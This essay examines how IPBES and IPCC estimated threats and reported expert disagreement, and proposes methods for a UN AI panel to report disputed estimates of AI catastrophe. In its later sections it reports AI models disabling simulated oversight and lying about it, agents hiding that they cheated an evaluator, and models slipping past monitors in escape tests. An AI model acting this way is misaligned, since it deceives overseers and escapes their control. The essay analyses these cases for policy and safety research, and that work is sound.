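That European figure comes from *A multi-taxon analysis of European Red Lists reveals major threats to biodiversity*, in which Hochkirch, Bilz and colleagues (2023) analysed 14,669 species, about a tenth of the continent's animals and plants, and found 24% of invertebrates threatened. When they used that share instead of the 10% for insects, the estimated number of threatened species worldwide rose to 1.97 million, give or take 0.23 million.

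The share of invertebrates that are threatened depends on how one treats species too poorly known to judge. These made up 24% of the invertebrates and 57% of the bees. Hochkirch and colleagues followed IUCN's practice of leaving them out, which amounts to assuming that they are threatened as often as the rest. Their figures imply about 1,360 threatened invertebrates out of 7,600. If all the poorly known species were safe, the share would be 18%, and if all were threatened, it would be 42%. Applied to insects worldwide, those extremes give totals of 1.6 and 3 million, a far wider range than the published margin.

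There are two further reasons to doubt the 24%. The invertebrates included molluscs, and 59% of Europe's freshwater molluscs are threatened, so the share for insects alone may well be lower. The assessors also chose groups according to their funders' priorities, without trying to make the selection representative. However, Europe does not seem unusual. Hochkirch and colleagues report that 15.7% of dragonflies and their relatives are threatened there and 16.1% worldwide, and the shares for birds are similarly close.

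More recent evidence also suggests that 10% was low. *One-quarter of freshwater fauna threatened with extinction* reports that 12% of dragonflies and damselflies assessed before 2013 were threatened, compared with 17% of those assessed later. The later assessments covered more of tropical America and Asia, where species tend to have smaller ranges. IUCN's *Mounting risks threaten survival of wild European pollinators* (2025) reports that the number of threatened butterfly species in Europe rose by 76% in a decade. But IUCN has assessed only 27,363 of more than seven million invertebrate species, and *This is the way the world ends*, an analysis of extinctions in Australia, warns that assessors may have concentrated on groups already known to be in trouble.

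Expert elicitation, a structured way of asking experts for estimates or probabilities, can also fill such a gap. For *Expert perspectives on global biodiversity loss and its drivers and impacts* (2023), Isbell, Balvanera and colleagues contacted scientists who had published on biodiversity in the previous decade and received 3,331 responses from 113 countries. Respondents answered for the species group and ecosystem they knew best. Their median estimate was that 30% of species had become threatened or extinct since 1500, with a range of 16–50%. The 629 specialists in land and freshwater invertebrates, which are mostly insects, also gave about 30%, with a range of 20–50%.

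These figures include species that are already extinct, so they are not directly comparable with the IPBES headline of one million. Taken at face value, 30% of 8.1 million species is about 2.4 million, with a range of 1.3 to 4 million. Even the lower end is above the IPBES figure. But the survey is not fully independent of IPBES, because its authors include Purvis and Sandra Díaz, a co-chair of the Global Assessment.

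Women and experts from poorer countries gave higher estimates than their colleagues. They also more often studied the places and species under greatest threat, which could explain the difference without any bias. Europe and Central Asia supplied twice as many responses as any other region, so a balanced sample would probably have produced a higher overall figure.

Isbell and colleagues also tested the experts' accuracy. For groups in which IUCN had assessed at least 80% of species, the experts' estimates were not systematically higher or lower than the Red List's. Many respondents will have known the Red List figures, though, which weakens this as evidence of accuracy. In a second test, 59 of the article's authors answered questions to which the researchers already had the answers. The classical model of elicitation uses such questions to give more weight to the people who do well on them.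 Weighting the estimates this way was more accurate than taking their median, but the median was accurate enough to use.

### What the headline lost

The one-million estimate was defensible because it rested on a large sample of real species, and because each input had a source that others could replace. Hochkirch and colleagues could revise it by changing one percentage, without arguing for a new theory, and everyone could see how the total changed. The original assessment also tended to use low inputs, and most of the later evidence has raised the estimate.

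The assessment also reached a figure of the same order from a second line of evidence. Ecologists often estimate the number of species *S* that an area *A* can support with the formula *S* = *cA*<sup>*z*</sup>, where *c* and *z* are constants. Reason quotes the rule of thumb that losing 90% of an ecosystem eliminates half its species, which implies a *z* of about 0.3. The assessment judged that habitats on land had lost 30% of their integrity. Treated as a loss of area, that would mean losing 1 − 0.7<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 10%, of species. The assessment itself estimated that 9% of 5.9 million land species, or more than 500,000, lack enough habitat to survive in the long run. This estimate did not depend on the 10% figure for insects, but some researchers think the method exaggerates. It also measures something different from the Red List, so the agreement is only rough support.

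The headline left out nearly everything that made the estimate defensible. Newspaper readers could not tell that most of the species were undiscovered, that almost half were insects, whose estimated threat rate was tentative, or that "threatened" might mean a 10% chance of extinction in a century. They also saw a single figure, although the inputs allowed a fivefold range. IPBES could have said that at least several hundred thousand species, and perhaps more than three million, are threatened. This would have been less memorable, but a government deciding whether to protect more land would probably have made the same decision.

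### Nothing to scale up from

To estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe in the same way, a panel would need a sample of worlds that had developed advanced AI and a count of those that then suffered a catastrophe. It has neither, so it has to rely on expert judgement, with no equivalent of the Red List to check that judgement against.

The best-known attempt is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, held from June to October 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues describe it in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The tournament brought together 80 experts on various dangers and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them, with prizes to encourage good arguments as well as accuracy. The tournament defined a catastrophe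 as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

| Median probability by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |

The two groups differed by a factor of about six on catastrophe and eight on extinction, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap.

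By 2025 the institute could score some of the tournament's short-term questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and this happened in July of that year. The experts came closer on that question, but across all the questions scored, the groups were about equally accurate, and people who had done well did not hold noticeably different views of the long-term risk of catastrophe. A panel therefore has little reason, based on these scores, to prefer either column of the table.

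Larger surveys have a different weakness, which is that the wording of a question can change the answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median respondent said 5%. Others were asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second event is one way the first could happen, so it cannot be more probable. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Many respondents evidently had no settled figure in mind, so whichever median a panel quoted would partly reflect the question's wording as well as the researchers' opinions.

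Surveys in 2025 focused more on why experts disagree. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters. One saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control, but 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas from safety research. A survey taken at one time can't show whether they would worry more if they knew the arguments, or whether they haven't spent time learning the arguments because they find them weak.

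The Forecasting Research Institute began publishing results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025. The panel surveys several hundred computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and industry staff every month for three years. Many questions concern things people can later measure, such as how much of American working time AI will assist. In early results, individuals disagreed widely, but there were few systematic differences between professions or between the experts and a comparison group of superforecasters. Over time, the panel should produce a record of whose forecasts were right, which surveys about extinction lack.

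### Are such probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should not use these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar events, as when an insurer prices car accidents, or a well-tested theory, as when astronomers calculate an asteroid's path. Estimates of AI catastrophe have neither, so they are personal judgements, and stating them precisely does not make them more reliable.

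They also doubt that a forecaster's good record elsewhere carries over, because ordinary scores reveal little about skill with very rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.1% chance to each of a hundred unrelated disasters, another gives 1% to each, and none of them happens. The first forecaster's estimates implied a 90% chance of that outcome, and the second's implied 37%. Even a hundred such tests, which nobody has for AI, would therefore favour the first forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1, although their estimates differ tenfold.

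Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments choose policies that are worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. This is sensible where such policies exist, and better security at AI companies is probably one. It helps less with expensive measures, such as halting the training of the most capable models, which might be worthwhile if the estimated risk is 20% and absurd if it is 0.1%.

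Defenders of the numbers reply that ministers will act on some estimate whether or not anyone states it. A government that does nothing because the risk is "speculative" has in effect treated it as small. Scott Alexander, a writer on forecasting, argued in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that people need some way to express different degrees of unlikeliness, and that percentages are a convenient one. The IPBES likelihood scale supports this, since "unlikely" covers everything below 33%. An expert who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and another who put it at 20% could both call it unlikely, and a reader would think they agreed.

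The 2025 results weaken another reply, that forecasters can prove their skill on nearer events, because accuracy on the short-term questions was barely related to views about the long term.

Both sides have a point, but about different uses of the figures. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a panel should not present a probability of catastrophe as a finding, like the share of birds under threat. IPBES's rules for its likelihood scale would not allow this either. But a panel can establish what experts believe and how much they disagree, and governments may reasonably want to know. The panel can use the figures as a record of opinion, provided that it doesn't merge them into one.

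### Ten experts and two averages

Suppose five experts put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and five put it at 20%. A panel that wants one number has to pool these estimates by some rule. The arithmetic mean gives 10.05%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten estimates and takes the tenth root, gives about 1.4%.

Both rules are defensible, but one gives an answer seven times the other, and no panel member believes either answer. If a costly safety measure were worthwhile only when the risk exceeded 5%, the first average would justify it and the second would not, so the statistician who chose the rule would have decided the policy, probably without intending to.

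The rules are sensitive to different features of the estimates. If the five sceptics lowered their estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%, the arithmetic mean would stay at about 10%, while the geometric mean would fall tenfold to 0.14%. A single expert who answered zero would pull the geometric mean to zero, whatever the other nine thought. The arithmetic mean makes sense for someone who believes that each camp is equally likely to be right. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks in multiples and wants an estimate ten times higher to count as much as one ten times lower. Neither assumption follows from the evidence about AI. The median doesn't avoid this problem, because it depends on which camp has more members on the panel.

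Pooling estimates is reasonable when people estimate the same thing in similar ways and their answers differ because each has seen a different part of it. The 629 invertebrate specialists in the survey by Isbell and colleagues were roughly in this position, and many of them gave estimates near the middle. In the example of the ten experts, nobody is near the middle. If the two camps also start from different ideas of what AI is, as Field's clusters suggest, the average does not describe any world that either camp has in mind.

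If a panel publishes separate estimates of 0.1% and 20%, a minister can ask how her decision would change if one camp were right. She couldn't recover those estimates from a published figure of 10%. Critics will complain that a panel that refuses to pool the estimates leaves ministers to do it themselves. Some ministers will average them, and a journalist may quote whichever is more alarming, but a minister who averages them herself at least knows that she has done so.

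### Publishing the chain of inputs

The million species could survive correction because its inputs were visible. An AI panel can ask for the same thing from experts who have no data to multiply, by having each group break its estimate into steps. In the table below, which again uses invented figures, each step assumes that the previous one has happened:

| Step | Sceptical group | Worried group |
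|---|---|---|
| AI systems become able to escape human control this century | 10% | 80% |
| At least one such system tries to | 10% | 50% |
| People fail to stop it before it causes a catastrophe | 10% | 50% |
| All three | 0.1% | 20% |

The final figures differ by a factor of 200. The steps show that this comes from an eightfold disagreement about what AI will be able to do and two fivefold disagreements about what would happen next. New evidence on any step can then change one input without reopening the whole argument, much as the European Red Lists changed the figure for insects. People who disagree can also use the breakdown to see where joint work, or adversarial collaboration, might be most useful.

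Chains like this can bias estimates downward, because enough steps make almost anything look improbable. The table also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, and a reader might mistake the last row for the total risk. A panel should therefore use few steps, as Colwell and colleagues tried to do with insects, and also ask each group to estimate the same outcome directly. If a group's direct estimate is 20% but its steps multiply to 4%, the group should explain the difference before the panel prints either figure.

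The panel would publish each group's range of estimates beside its median, because a median of 20% could come from five people who all say 20% or from five whose answers run from 2% to 60%. It would print the exact question, the date and the number of people asked. It would group experts by the reasons they give rather than by profession, because every profession may include both sceptics and people who are worried. A median is harmless when the answers form one cluster, but if they form two, the headline should include both, for example: "Five of the ten experts put the risk at about 0.1% and five at about 20%; they disagree most about what AI systems will be able to do."

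All of this should be published on the same day as the headline. IPBES took three weeks to release even a draft of the chapter behind the one million figure, and people meanwhile argued about the figure without being able to see how IPBES had reached it.

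## Reporting disagreement that does not close

A minister can see from a headline with two figures, 0.1% and 20%, that experts disagree, but she can't do much with it until she also knows why they disagree and what might change their minds. IPBES has a rule about this, though it leaves authors a lot of discretion.

Under the procedures its Plenary adopted in January 2015, IPBES asks authors to describe different and possibly controversial views, and asks the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel to help resolve major differences. These aims can conflict. If the Expert Panel settles a dispute before publication, the authors have no disagreement left to describe, and readers cannot tell whether evidence resolved it or one side gave up.

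The IPCC has a clearer procedure for when members cannot agree to approve a report. Under its rules, which IPBES reproduces on its website, those members explain their differing views and can ask for them to be recorded. Differences about science go in the report itself, while differences about policy go in the report of the meeting. This protects a scientific minority, but somebody must first decide which differences are scientific. Members of an AI panel could disagree about that too, because one may regard a forecast of losing control of AI as science and another may regard it as advocacy.

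Nobody seems to have counted how many of the disputes in IPBES chapters reach the summaries for policymakers. As the honey bee example showed, an author can remove a dispute from the text by rewording it, without writing anything false. The IPCC is a better source for a real dispute that people have followed over several years.

### A dispute about ice sheets

In *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, Hulme describes how the IPCC projected sea-level rise for its fourth assessment, published in 2007. The chapter team discounted new and still uncertain research on how ice sheets move. The climate scientist James Hansen called the projections troublingly conservative and blamed the need for consensus, which he thought had kept experts from exploring more extreme possibilities. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that governments now needed "a full exploration of uncertainty" more than consensus,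 because unlikely outcomes at the edge of the range could matter a great deal.

In 2021 the IPCC still had low confidence about whether, and how fast, the Antarctic ice sheets might add substantially to sea-level rise. Fourteen years before, the earlier team had largely kept this question out of its projections because it could not put a reliable number on the new research. But an engineer who designed a sea wall for the agreed range might not have realised that the range left out much of the rise that could overtop the wall.

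An AI panel would face the same temptation more often. Its members could agree fairly quickly on the harms that AI already causes, but they would argue for another day over each sentence about catastrophe.

### The case for speaking with one voice

Sir John Houghton, who co-chaired the scientific part of the first IPCC assessment in 1990, admitted in his foreword that the authors had been unable to accommodate a minority of opinions. He nevertheless called the assessment an authoritative statement of the views of the international scientific community, because peer review had helped produce "a high degree of consensus". Many people share his assumption that scientists who follow the same rules of reasoning should reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. When scientists disagree, a politician may suspect that they have not tried hard enough or that their own values have influenced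 their conclusions.

Consensus also gives negotiators a starting point. For years the IPCC put the warming that would eventually follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Scientists had agreed only on the limits, but Hulme cites research which found that this range anchored the policy debate. An agreed range would be less useful for AI. The climate limits differ by a factor of three, while estimates of 0.1% and 20% differ by a factor of 200, so a government could use that range to justify almost any policy.

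Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, make the case for the UN Panel in particular. They fear that without an agreed scientific foundation, policies on AI will keep being "torn down and rebuilt". One of their examples is genetically modified crops. After decades of studies, scientists largely agreed that approved crops posed no greater health risk than conventional ones. This agreement did not end the controversy, but it let the public argument move on to the questions of ethics, economics and governance that divided people.

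Velasco and colleagues' own account of the history of science suggests that AI is not ready for this. They follow the historian Thomas Kuhn, who held that a field begins with many competing theories and no agreed ground rules, and only later acquires a shared framework. Research on catastrophic AI risk looks much more like a field at the beginning. Velasco and colleagues also describe consensus as the endpoint of rigorous work in which different methods converge. A panel can report that kind of consensus, but its members cannot reach it by negotiating over a draft.

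Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argues that AI policy has ways of producing and synthesising evidence but no genuine mechanism for forming consensus, and that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, should supply one. He considers the International AI Safety Report, which he helped to write, the best synthesis available, but does not want its team to take on consensus-building as well. He wrote the article before the UN Panel existed.

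Bommasani takes the IPCC as his model, saying that its authors discuss their differences at length without voting and that its reports attach comments reflecting dissent from authors and reviewers. Hulme's account is less encouraging. The IPCC allows formal minority reports on its summaries for policymakers, but its members rarely use them. Before the sixth assessment, the IPCC asked chapter teams to seek the "full range of views" without saying exactly what this meant or how to do it.

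### What agreement can hide

Some philosophers think that requiring agreement is itself harmful, because members who want to protect their group's authority have a reason to agree early, even when the evidence does not justify it. The political scientist David Guston has proposed that scientific panels vote instead. He calls it undemocratic for a panel to hide its disagreements and its members' interests under "a cloak of consensus".

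Hulme reports three conditions, from the philosopher Boaz Miller, under which agreement among experts shows that they know something. The experts must share standards of evidence, different lines of evidence must appear to converge, and the people who agree must come from varied social backgrounds. The finding that wild bees decline away from field margins meets the first two conditions reasonably well. So does the finding that AI agents sometimes break instructions, which rests on both experiments and real incidents. But AI researchers have no shared standard for how much a laboratory result reveals about a far more capable system, so if a panel did agree on the chance of a permanent loss of control, its agreement would be weak evidence of knowledge.

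Another argument against consensus is that visible dissent can make a report more trustworthy, because it shows that the panel gave the minority a fair hearing. Wallace, Wagner-Rizvi and colleagues (2025) list "transparent documentation of dissenting views" among the things a planned international panel on drug-resistant infections will need to be credible, alongside peer review and protection from political influence.

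Judges often disagree, and people usually accept the majority's ruling because they accept the procedure. Unlike a court, which has to decide the case, a scientific panel can leave a question open, so if anything it has less reason to demand agreement.

The most practical objection to reporting dissent is that opponents of regulation would quote the dissenters and ignore everyone else, and they probably would. But Hulme points out that many critics of the IPCC share Houghton's premise that proper science leads to unanimity, so they treat a single dissenter as a refutation. A panel that had never claimed unanimity would be less exposed to this attack, especially if it printed the size of the minority next to the minority's argument.

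IPBES has tended to seek wording that everyone can accept. Montana (2016) asked how IPBES's consensus-based processes could take account of divergent perspectives, and typologies, such as the one for values, are part of the answer. Typologies work fairly well when the dispute is about what matters, but they don't help much when one expert expects a catastrophe and another does not, because at most one of them can be right.

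### How the AI reports word disagreement

Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" on its preliminary report, where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". The Panel considers documenting disagreements part of its job, but it explicitly reports disagreement among experts on only two subjects in the main text.

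Experts disagree about AI's part in elections and its effect on the economy. Some link recent election cases to interference using AI, and others contest this. In a full-automation scenario, output rises roughly tenfold, while conservative forecasts put AI's contribution to productivity at under 1% over ten years.

In a footnote, the Panel also reports why economic forecasts differ, which is more useful than a range alone. In a recent survey, economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and superforecasters made forecasts for several scenarios of AI progress. Most of their disagreement remained even when they considered the same scenario. They disagreed much more about how labour markets would absorb AI than about how fast AI would advance. A government that wanted to narrow the dispute would therefore learn more from studying firms and workers than from another set of AI benchmarks.

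It has no comparable passage on loss of control. Readers cannot tell whether the members agreed on the few sentences they wrote about it or disagreed so deeply that they left the rest out.

The International AI Safety Report is much more direct about disagreement. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control "varies greatly". They cite six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible and four for the view that they are not, so readers can look up who holds each position. They also trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. In their chapter on work, they trace disagreement among economists partly to whether they expect AI to eventually perform nearly all tasks more cheaply than people. They don't say how many experts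 hold each view or what evidence might change it.

The interim version of that report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024 and had a page headed "Differing views", where the nominated advisers could have any remaining disagreement noted. The page has two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland. He found the tone excessively negative and worried that policymakers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted future editions to cover AI's effects on society and the use of human rights assessments, whose absence he considered a significant omission.

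Those were reasonable complaints, but neither disputes a finding. Elsewhere in the same document, the experts say they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Hardly any of that disagreement appears on the page for differing views, probably because the page was open to the nominated advisers and not to the scientists who wrote the text. The contents list of the 2026 edition lists no such page.

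### Signed minority statements

A panel can claim broad agreement in very different situations. Imagine that the UN Panel's forty members each vote on a hundred findings. In one case, each member rejects one minor finding, and no two members reject the same one. In another, eighteen members reject the finding that AI systems may escape human control, and everyone accepts the other ninety-nine. The panel could honestly claim a broad consensus in both cases. The second case would show more agreement by a crude count, with 18 rejections out of 4,000 votes compared with 40 in the first, even though the panel is split 22 to 18 on its most important question.

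The remedy is to print the number of members who reject each main finding and let them explain why in a minority statement. They would quote the exact sentence they dispute, cite evidence to the same standard as the rest of the report, and say what would change their minds. A limit of perhaps 300 words would keep the statement readable. Those who drafted the finding would reply at the same length on the same page, so that nobody could circulate the objection without the answer.

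Requiring two signatures would stop a single member from attaching an essay to every chapter. It would also silence someone who is alone and right, though that person's dissent would still appear in the vote count. Some members might not dare to sign, such as when their government or employer has a strong interest in the finding, so the panel should let people vote anonymously.

The United Nations offered a personal message from the UN Panel's two co-chairs alongside the preliminary report, so members can evidently speak for themselves without leaving the Panel. The other thirty-eight members could have the same opportunity when they disagree.

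### Cruxes

Minority statements record a dispute but do little to narrow it. To narrow it, the two sides need to find a crux, a question whose answer would change at least one side's mind. A crux is most useful to a panel if people can observe the answer within a few years and agree beforehand on who will judge it.

An invented example shows how to measure the value of a crux. A worried expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. Both consider whether, by 2030, independent testers will find an AI system that can keep itself running against its operators' wishes.

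| | Worried expert | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find such a system | 60% | 10% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 26% | 0.55% | 25.45 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 11% | 0.05% | 10.95 points |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 20% | 0.1% | 19.9 points |

Each expert's current estimate is the average of their two conditional estimates, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. For the worried expert, 0.6 × 26% + 0.4 × 11% = 20%. Neither expert can therefore expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average, but the gap between them can still be expected to shrink because they disagree about which answer is coming. If a neutral observer takes the midpoint of their forecasts, 35%, the expected gap is 0.35 × 25.45 + 0.65 × 10.95, or about 16 points. Learning the answer would close about four of the twenty points on average.

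The average does not show that the gap in percentage points widens if the testers do find such a system. This happens even though the sceptic's estimate rises more than fivefold. The two estimates would move closer only if the testers found no such system, and then almost entirely because the worried expert's estimate had fallen. To move the sceptic as far, the panel would need a different question, so it should ask each side separately what would change its mind.

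### Adversarial collaboration

People who disagree are often poor at guessing what would persuade the other side. In an adversarial collaboration, they find out by agreeing on the questions, sharing evidence and writing up the result jointly. IPBES has no such procedure. Its review editors can insist that a chapter reflect a controversy, but they do not bring the opponents together to design a test.

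The best-known attempt on AI risk is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, which had also run the 2022 tournament. They recruited 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried participants were all specialists in relevant fields, and their median estimate of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%. The participants looked together for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most shift their views.

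Neither group moved substantially towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. If that is right, most of the disagreement could remain at the end of the decade, whatever people learn before then.

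The groups' estimates were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. The sceptics then gave a median of 30% and the worried group 40%. Many of the sceptics evidently doubted that advanced AI was safe, but expected its worst effects to come later or to fall short of an existential catastrophe. A minister who knew only the figures for 2100 would misunderstand what the two sides disagreed about.

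With only 22 participants, the figures are weak evidence about experts in general. Almost everyone's opinion also matched their background, so the study cannot separate the effects of specialist knowledge from those of a forecaster's habits. A panel that repeated the exercise should include sceptical AI researchers and worried superforecasters.

The effort would probably be worthwhile for a panel, even if nobody changed their mind. The participants listed questions on which each side had committed itself in advance, and they discovered an area of agreement that perhaps neither side would have predicted.

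### An entry on loss of control

The claim that AI systems could escape human control with catastrophic results is a good test case for these tools. Bengio and colleagues give a usable definition of this scenario, in which one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They also name three conditions that would all have to hold. The systems must have the necessary abilities and tend to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them where they can do damage.

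Organising the entry by condition works better than describing two camps, because many experts are worried about one condition and relaxed about another. A panel might print something like this:

| | Reasons for worry | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI agents complete steadily longer tasks without help, and are getting better at research and hacking | An escape would require many abilities at once, over long periods, against people trying to stop it |
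| Tendency | Training can instil goals that nobody intended, and more capable systems find more loopholes | The worst behaviour comes mostly from artificial tests, some of which push the system towards it |
| Opportunity | Competition rewards companies that give AI more access and fewer checks | Companies can limit access, and monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time |
| What would change this view | Outside testers plant sabotage in two successive generations of models, and monitors catch at least 99% of it | Outside testers find a system that can keep running for a week while a skilled team tries to stop it |
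| Next review | 30 June 2027, or within thirty days of a serious incident | The same |

The thresholds of 99% and a week are only examples. The people who hold each view should set their own thresholds, and each side should confirm that the other has described its view fairly. Some will say that no result before 2030 could change their minds. The panel should report that too, so that governments know not to wait for an answer.

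Both sides should be able to accept much of the evidence on ability. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of task AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They also judged that agents could not yet sustain the independent operation needed to escape. Five months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave a doubling time of four to seven months for certain software tasks, and expected agents to take on work that occupies a programmer for days or weeks. The evidence for doubt is ageing quickly. The February report illustrated the limits of self-replication with tests of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which were already old models. An entry that cited those tests without their date would mislead readers.

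The experiments on tendency are clear, but people draw different lessons from them. In one, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct without making the answers better. Worried readers see goals going wrong in ways that developers did not foresee, while sceptical readers see ordinary engineering faults in simple settings, which researchers noticed and explained.

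The same division applies to stronger cases. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Because of the instruction, this is weak evidence of what a model would do unprompted, but it shows what a model might do for a careless or malicious user.

### The same evidence, read twice

Two documents from late 2026 would belong in the entry because both sides can accept their facts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September, covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly, and it judged the behaviour misaligned. It found no attempt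 at concealment in the four cases.

Someone who is worried would stress that the models carried on despite signs that the systems were real, and that too much persistence was enough to do harm, even without hostile goals. A sceptic would argue that the main failure was human, because people had asked the models to attack computers and had misinformed them about where they were. It also matters that the Claude models did not conceal what they did, whereas the agents in the OpenAI incident that the UN Panel examined tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator. Anyone who cites the Claude cases as typical, in either direction, should also mention the OpenAI incident.

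The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December, bears more directly on the argument for doubt. The institute reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute added that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

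A sceptic can fairly object that the enclosures were weak, that the monitor had limited information and that the models were following orders. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether a model would try to escape on its own. But one of the main reasons for doubt is the belief that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour, and the institute's results make that harder to rely on. The monitoring results matter less to a sceptic who thinks AI will never have the necessary abilities, though the pace of progress is a problem for that position too.

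Neither document is likely to settle much, partly because nobody had to say beforehand what they expected it to show. Once a result is known, both sides can usually interpret it to fit their view. A panel can prevent some of this by asking for predictions with each entry. Before June 2027, for example, members could record how often they expect the institute's next monitors to miss an escape attempt, and whether they expect any company to report an AI agent that resisted its operators outside a test. The review would print those predictions beside the results, including the wrong ones.

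## Government approval and the time an assessment takes

IPBES authors decide how the chapters describe a disagreement, but governments make the final decision on how the summary for policymakers describes it. The two AI bodies have no government approval stage. Approval gives governments a reason to support the findings, but it also gives them a chance to weaken the findings and takes time that an AI panel may not have.

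### The last twelve weeks

Authors submit their final drafts twelve weeks before the Plenary meets, which leaves time to edit them and translate the summary into the UN's six official languages. Governments can send written comments between eight and two weeks before the meeting. According to IPBES, these comments help the authors prepare but do not lead to a revised draft. A government that wants a change must ask for it again at the meeting.

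At an IPBES Plenary session, a working group goes through the summary for policymakers line by line and passes the result to the full Plenary. Observers, but not journalists, can watch. Under the IPBES procedures, governments *approve* every line of the summary by consensus. They *accept* the chapters, which means they agree only that the chapters are comprehensive and balanced.

Consensus lets any government block any sentence. At the 2024 session, 97 member governments registered. If each independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a particular sentence, the chance of at least one objection would be 1 − 0.99<sup>97</sup>, or about 62%. The figure is only an illustration, because governments often object in groups, but approval can be slow even when nearly all governments accept nearly every sentence.

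### What authors can refuse

The co-chairs and the heads of chapters attend the session to keep changes to the summary consistent with the chapters. They sit on the podium, defend the findings and advise on new wording. Suppose a delegate asks for a sentence saying that a certain pesticide is harmless to bees. If nothing in the chapters supports it, the authors can say so, and the sentence should not go in. The authors have no vote, because only governments belong to the Plenary, but a single government they convince can block the sentence.

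Authors have much less power over deletions. Suppose they conclude in their chapters that pesticides, parasites and habitat loss all harm bees, but one government will not accept the sentence about pesticides. A summary that mentions only parasites and habitat loss would not contradict the chapters, so the authors could object that it is unbalanced but not that any sentence in it is false.

A finding left out of the summary would remain in its chapter, where fewer people would see it. *The Politics of Approval*, a study of government approval at the IPCC, notes that summaries are the IPCC's most widely circulated products and that their sentences end up in ministers' speeches and media coverage.

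After the session, the authors edit the chapters to match the approved summary. IPBES allows only minor corrections and changes needed for consistency. It also publishes the review drafts, so a determined reader could check whether a compromise between diplomats had altered a chapter.

### Two negotiations in Windhoek

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service of the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), covers these sessions in detail. Its *IPBES 11 Highlights* (2024) discloses that the IPBES Secretariat helped pay for its coverage of the December 2024 session in Windhoek, Namibia. The account is unflattering, so the funding does not seem to have influenced it much.

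Governments had two summaries to approve in Windhoek. One was for the Nexus Assessment, which covers the links between biodiversity, water, food, health and climate. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–16 December 2024* (2024), 165 experts had worked on it for three years, and governments had already had three chances to comment. The organisers set aside 16 hours for the summary, but the talks took roughly twice as long, or about fifty minutes for each of its 39 messages, without counting the figures.

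The worst dispute was over trade. One passage said that what people consume in one place affects land, wildlife and the climate in many others, through the supply chains for food and other goods. Some delegations would not accept it, and a frustrated delegate invoked the rules of procedure. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin suggested that commercial interests, such as the international meat trade, were behind some of the objections.

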